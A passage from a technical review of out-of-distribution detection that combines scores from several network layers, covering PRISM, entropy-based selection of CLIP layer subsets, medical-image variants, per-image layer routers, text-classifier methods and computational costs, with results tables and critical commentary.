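| Mahalanobis, penultimate layer | 88.7% | 63.8% | 89.8% | 83.5% | 95.3% |
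| Mahalanobis, several layers, fitted weights | 91.8% | 78.2% | 54.4% | 98.4% | 93.8% |
| Gram matrices | 91.8% | 85.0% | 85.6% | 75.1% | 97.6% |
| PRISM | 94.5% | 86.6% | 90.0% | 94.9% | 96.6% |

Fitted weights gave the best medical result, but on ImageNet-1K they turned a good single-layer detector into one barely better than chance. PRISM is close to the best in every column, which is its main advantage for a user who does not know what outliers to expect.

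PRISM's average on ImageNet-1K is no real improvement on the penultimate layer's, and it remains weak on near outliers. On SSB-hard it reached 68.8%, compared with 75.5% for relative Mahalanobis. With CIFAR-10 as ID and CIFAR-100 as the outliers, nearest neighbours did better (89.9% vs. 88.4%). PRISM's lead on CIFAR-10 comes in large part from very distant outliers, such as microscope images, which Krumpl and colleagues added to the usual test sets.

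The gain seems to come more from the joined features than from the product. The distance alone averaged 92.2% AUROC across the large-scale tests, compared with 93.5% for the full score. On the medical tasks, the residual alone did slightly better than both together (95.7% vs. 94.9%).

### Subsets of CLIP's layers

*Mysteries of the Deep* examines which layers to combine in large pretrained models, and whether a user can choose them without outliers. The experiments covered seven vision backbones. CLIP, SigLIP 2 and Perception Encoder were trained to match images with text. DINOv2, MAE and MoCo v3 were trained on images without labels. The seventh was a supervised vision transformer.

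Let $t_c$ be CLIP's vector for a short text about class $c$, such as "a photo of a" followed by the class name, and let $v_\ell(x)$ be the image vector from layer $\ell$. The score at that layer is the highest softmax probability,

$$S_\ell(x)=\max_c\frac{\exp\bigl(\cos(v_\ell(x),t_c)/\tau\bigr)}{\sum_j\exp\bigl(\cos(v_\ell(x),t_j)/\tau\bigr)},$$

with temperature $\tau$. For models with a classification head, the experiments applied the head to each layer and took the ordinary softmax confidence.

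With ImageNet-1K as the in-distribution dataset, the final layer was usually the best single layer, with a few exceptions such as DINOv2's third layer, which had a lower FPR95. Averaging the scores of several layers, always including the final one, often worked better than using the final layer alone, and combining three to six layers gave the best results. CLIP's smaller models improved the most, while the supervised transformer hardly changed. Adding many layers made detection worse for the larger CLIP ViT-L/14 and for Perception Encoder.

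CLIP's layers may combine well because they differ from one another yet often predict the same class. Measurements of similarity between layers support this explanation, but they cover only a few model families, which also differ in training data and objective.

The single-layer results may underestimate the earlier layers. CLIP's final projection maps image features to vectors that can be compared with text, but it was trained only on the final layer's output, and the experiments applied it to every other layer too. In CLIP's ResNet, the earlier layers also had the wrong number of channels for this projection, so their features first passed through a fixed random projection. An early layer could therefore score poorly because the projection doesn't suit it, even if its features distinguish in-distribution from out-of-distribution images. A distance fitted to each layer's own features would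 avoid this problem.

### Choosing the subset by entropy

To select a subset $C$ of layers, the method computes the average score

$$S_C(x)=\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{\ell\in C}S_\ell(x)$$

for a set of ID images and sorts the results into the bins of a histogram. If $p_b$ is the share of images in bin $b$, the method chooses the subset with the lowest entropy,

$$H(C)=-\sum_b p_b\log p_b,\qquad C^*=\arg\min_C H(C).$$

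Low entropy means that the ID images have similar scores. For CLIP, the selection took about 50 seconds on one graphics card. It lowered the average FPR95 considerably for two CLIP models:

| Outliers | ViT-B/16: final layer | ViT-B/16: chosen subset | ViT-B/32: final layer | ViT-B/32: chosen subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 30.67% | 15.98% | 33.85% | 12.02% |
| SUN | 37.41% | 45.58% | 40.99% | 28.98% |
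| Places | 43.67% | 35.71% | 46.71% | 35.69% |
| Textures | 57.34% | 25.51% | 60.90% | 39.36% |
| Average | 42.27% | 30.70% | 45.61% | 29.01% |

With ViT-B/16, the FPR95 rose by 8 points on SUN but fell on Places, although both sets contain scenes. The average FPR95 on the near-outlier sets, NINCO and SSB-hard, fell from 85.1% to 74.8%. For ViT-L/14, the average on the four sets in the table barely changed (37.16% to 37.09%).

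With Pascal-VOC, a smaller set of photographs, as ID, the ViT-B/16 average fell from 40.2% to 27.0%. SeTAR with patch-level scores, a competing method that uses only the final layer, did better, with an average of 26.7% and a higher AUROC, although the text calls 27.0% the best average result.

The criterion's basic weakness is that it does not account for outliers. A score that is the same for every image puts all of them in one bin, which gives the lowest possible entropy, zero, but separates nothing. The method can also fail when scores vary. Suppose that eight ID images fall evenly into four bins under one subset, and that seven of them share a bin under another. The entropies are 1.39 and 0.38, so the method selects the second subset, even if every outlier would land in the same bin as those seven images. In terms of the ratio $\delta/\sigma$ from the discussion of neural collapse, low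 entropy indicates a small spread $\sigma$ but does not measure the outliers' displacement $\delta$.

Subsets with lower entropy tended to have a lower FPR95 in both CLIP models, so the criterion was informative there. It is less clear how much it contributed, because choosing layers at random worked about as well on average, though less consistently. De la Jara and colleagues later found that random subsets containing the final layer often beat the final layer alone by more than 12 points of FPR95. Much of the improvement therefore seems to come simply from averaging several of CLIP's layers.

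Only four layer combinations were among the fifty best for both ImageNet-1K and Pascal-VOC. These four had an average FPR95 of 30.0%, compared with 28.8% for subsets chosen by entropy separately for each dataset. Using one of the four for both datasets would therefore have been only slightly worse, although finding them required the test outliers. The paper nevertheless concludes that a fixed subset cannot work for both.

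When scores are averaged over layers, the gap between the mean ID score and the mean outlier score is the average of the single-layer gaps, so it cannot exceed the largest of them. A proposition in the appendix, that the average has a larger gap than any single layer, is therefore false. Averaging can help only by reducing the spread of the scores, as in the worked example.

### Several histograms for small medical datasets

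The entropy also depends on the number of bins. With few bins, different scores fall into the same bin, and with many bins and few images, which bins stay empty depends on chance. In *Layer Selection in VLMs for Zero-Shot OOD Detection via Multi-Resolution Entropy Estimation*, Rai, Di Salvo and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on brain scans, with fewer than 1,000 ID images. Varying the number of bins between 4 and 64 changed the AUROC of the selected subset by up to 19.3 points.

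Their remedy is to compute the entropy with 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 bins and choose the subset with the lowest average,

$$\bar H(C)=\frac15\sum_{k=1}^{5}H_k(C).$$

They tested it on two medical relatives of CLIP, UniMedCLIP and BioMedCLIP, and allowed at most four layers. For tissue images, the near outliers came from other cancer types, species and scanners, and the far outliers were images of single cells. For brain MRI, the near outliers were CT scans, and the far outliers showed other organs. These are AUROCs:

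| ID data | Model | Outliers | Final layer | One histogram | Five histograms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue | UniMedCLIP | Near | 50.5% | 29.1% | 54.6% |
| Tissue | UniMedCLIP | Far | 84.3% | 97.1% | 97.4% |
| Tissue | BioMedCLIP | Near | 52.7% | 32.1% | 36.4% |
| Tissue | BioMedCLIP | Far | 46.3% | 99.8% | 99.5% |
| Brain MRI | UniMedCLIP | Near | 55.2% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Brain MRI | UniMedCLIP | Far | 8.6% | 97.7% | 99.2% |
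| Brain MRI | BioMedCLIP | Near | 90.4% | 50.0% | 97.3% |
| Brain MRI | BioMedCLIP | Far | 49.0% | 60.7% | 100.0% |

Using five histograms made the selection more stable and greatly improved results on brain scans with BioMedCLIP, but the criterion's basic weakness remains. On near outliers for tissue, the subset chosen with BioMedCLIP performed well below chance, with an FPR95 of 100%. The ID scores were concentrated, but the outliers tended to score higher.

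Rai and colleagues tested UniMedCLIP's layers one at a time and found that early layers were best for tissue and middle layers were best for brain scans. The advantage that CLIP's final layer usually has on ordinary photographs therefore does not carry over to these medical images, even when the final projection is reused in the same way.

### Choosing layers for each image

De la Jara and colleagues' small network, or router, picks a subset of CLIP's layers for each image. In ViT-B/16, which has 12 layers, it can choose any subset of up to nine that includes the last, which gives

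$$\sum_{r=0}^{8}\binom{11}{r}=1{,}981$$

possibilities. Subset $i$ gives an image the average of its layers' scores, $E_i(x)$. To compare subsets during training, the method uses

$$D_i(x)=\frac{E_i(x)-b_i}{\sigma_i},$$

where $b_i$ is the value that 95% of the ID training images exceed and $\sigma_i$ is their standard deviation. The router reads the image's features, averaged over the layers. It learns to prefer subsets with a high $D_i$ for ID images and a low $D_i$ for photographs retrieved from the web. Many subsets perform almost equally well, so the training target spreads over the 32 best for each image instead of insisting on one. The final detector averages the scores from five routers.

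One experiment held the subsets, the layer scores and the web photographs fixed and changed only how the detector selected a subset:

| Selection | Average FPR95 on ImageNet-1K |
|---|---|
| Final layer only | 45.6% |
| One subset for all images, chosen with the web photographs | 34.6% |
| For each image, the subset with the highest score | 28.9% |
| Router | 18.9% |
| Oracle that knows which images are outliers | 7.1% |

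The fall from 34.6% to 18.9% is the fair measure of the effect of choosing layers per image. The entropy method's 30.7% is not a like-for-like baseline because it uses a different layer score and lacks the extra comparison of image patches used here. The oracle's 7.1% is not a realistic target because the oracle has 1,981 scores to pick from. Always taking a high score for ID images and a low one for outliers would improve the result even if the differences between subsets were noise.

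The router may do more than find the most informative layers. The detector returns $E_i(x)$ rather than $D_i(x)$, and some subsets give every image a lower score than other subsets do, so the router could mark an image as suspicious by choosing a low-scoring subset. But it cannot work only by recognizing web photographs, because networks trained directly to distinguish them from ID images had an FPR95 above 54% on the test outliers.

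The improvement also varied with the model and the measure. For ViT-B/32, the router's FPR95 was 28.6%, almost the same as the entropy method's 29.0%. For ViT-B/16 on Textures, the router had a lower AUROC than the entropy method (90.6% vs. 94.8%). Single routers that differed only in their random starting weights and data order had FPR95s from 21% to 28%, which is why the method averages five.

### Text classifiers

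Layers can also be combined in networks that classify text. Darrin, Staerman and colleagues (2024), in *Unsupervised Layer-wise Score Aggregation for Textual OOD Detection*, found that the last layer of a text encoder was rarely the best place to compute an anomaly score. They combined the scores of all layers without using outliers and came close to the performance of an oracle's choice of the best single layer, on tasks with up to 77 classes. Jelenić, Jukić and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection by Leveraging Between-Layer Transformation Smoothness*, measured how sharply a small change in one layer's representation changes the next layer's. They found that the transformations between layers tend to be smoother for ID texts than for outliers. Their detector needs no access to the training data, which can help when only the trained classifier is available.

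### Costs

Reading more layers usually adds little computation, because the network already calculates them. PRISM added less than 1% to the inference time of a ResNet-50 for batches of at least 16 images. In *Mysteries of the Deep*, CLIP's ResNet needed on average 11% more time and 12% more memory, partly because of the random projections. De la Jara and colleagues' router added 0.1 milliseconds per image to a detector that already scored all 12 layers.

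Storage depends more on the method. For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-1K, prototypes for 1,000 classes at all four stages contain 3.84 million numbers, which take up about 15 megabytes at four bytes each. A nearest-neighbour detector that kept the same features for all 1.2 million training images would need about 18 gigabytes. A joint covariance matrix for the 3,840 combined features has 14.7 million entries, while separate matrices for the four stages have 5.6 million in total. PRISM avoids inverting such a large matrix by first reducing the features to 512 dimensions. Sparse autoencoders require training an extra network for every layer, which Karmacharya and colleagues describe as a significant burden for very large models.

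A single combined score needs only one threshold, which a user can set with ID images. Separate thresholds, like those of the multi-branch detector, are harder to set. But in a single score, weak layers can dilute strong ones. Rai and colleagues found that BioMedCLIP's AUROC on near outliers for tissue fell when the average included too many layers. De la Jara and colleagues found that averaging all 24 layers of ViT-L/14 sharply worsened detection, and they got their best result for that model with subsets of at most four layers.
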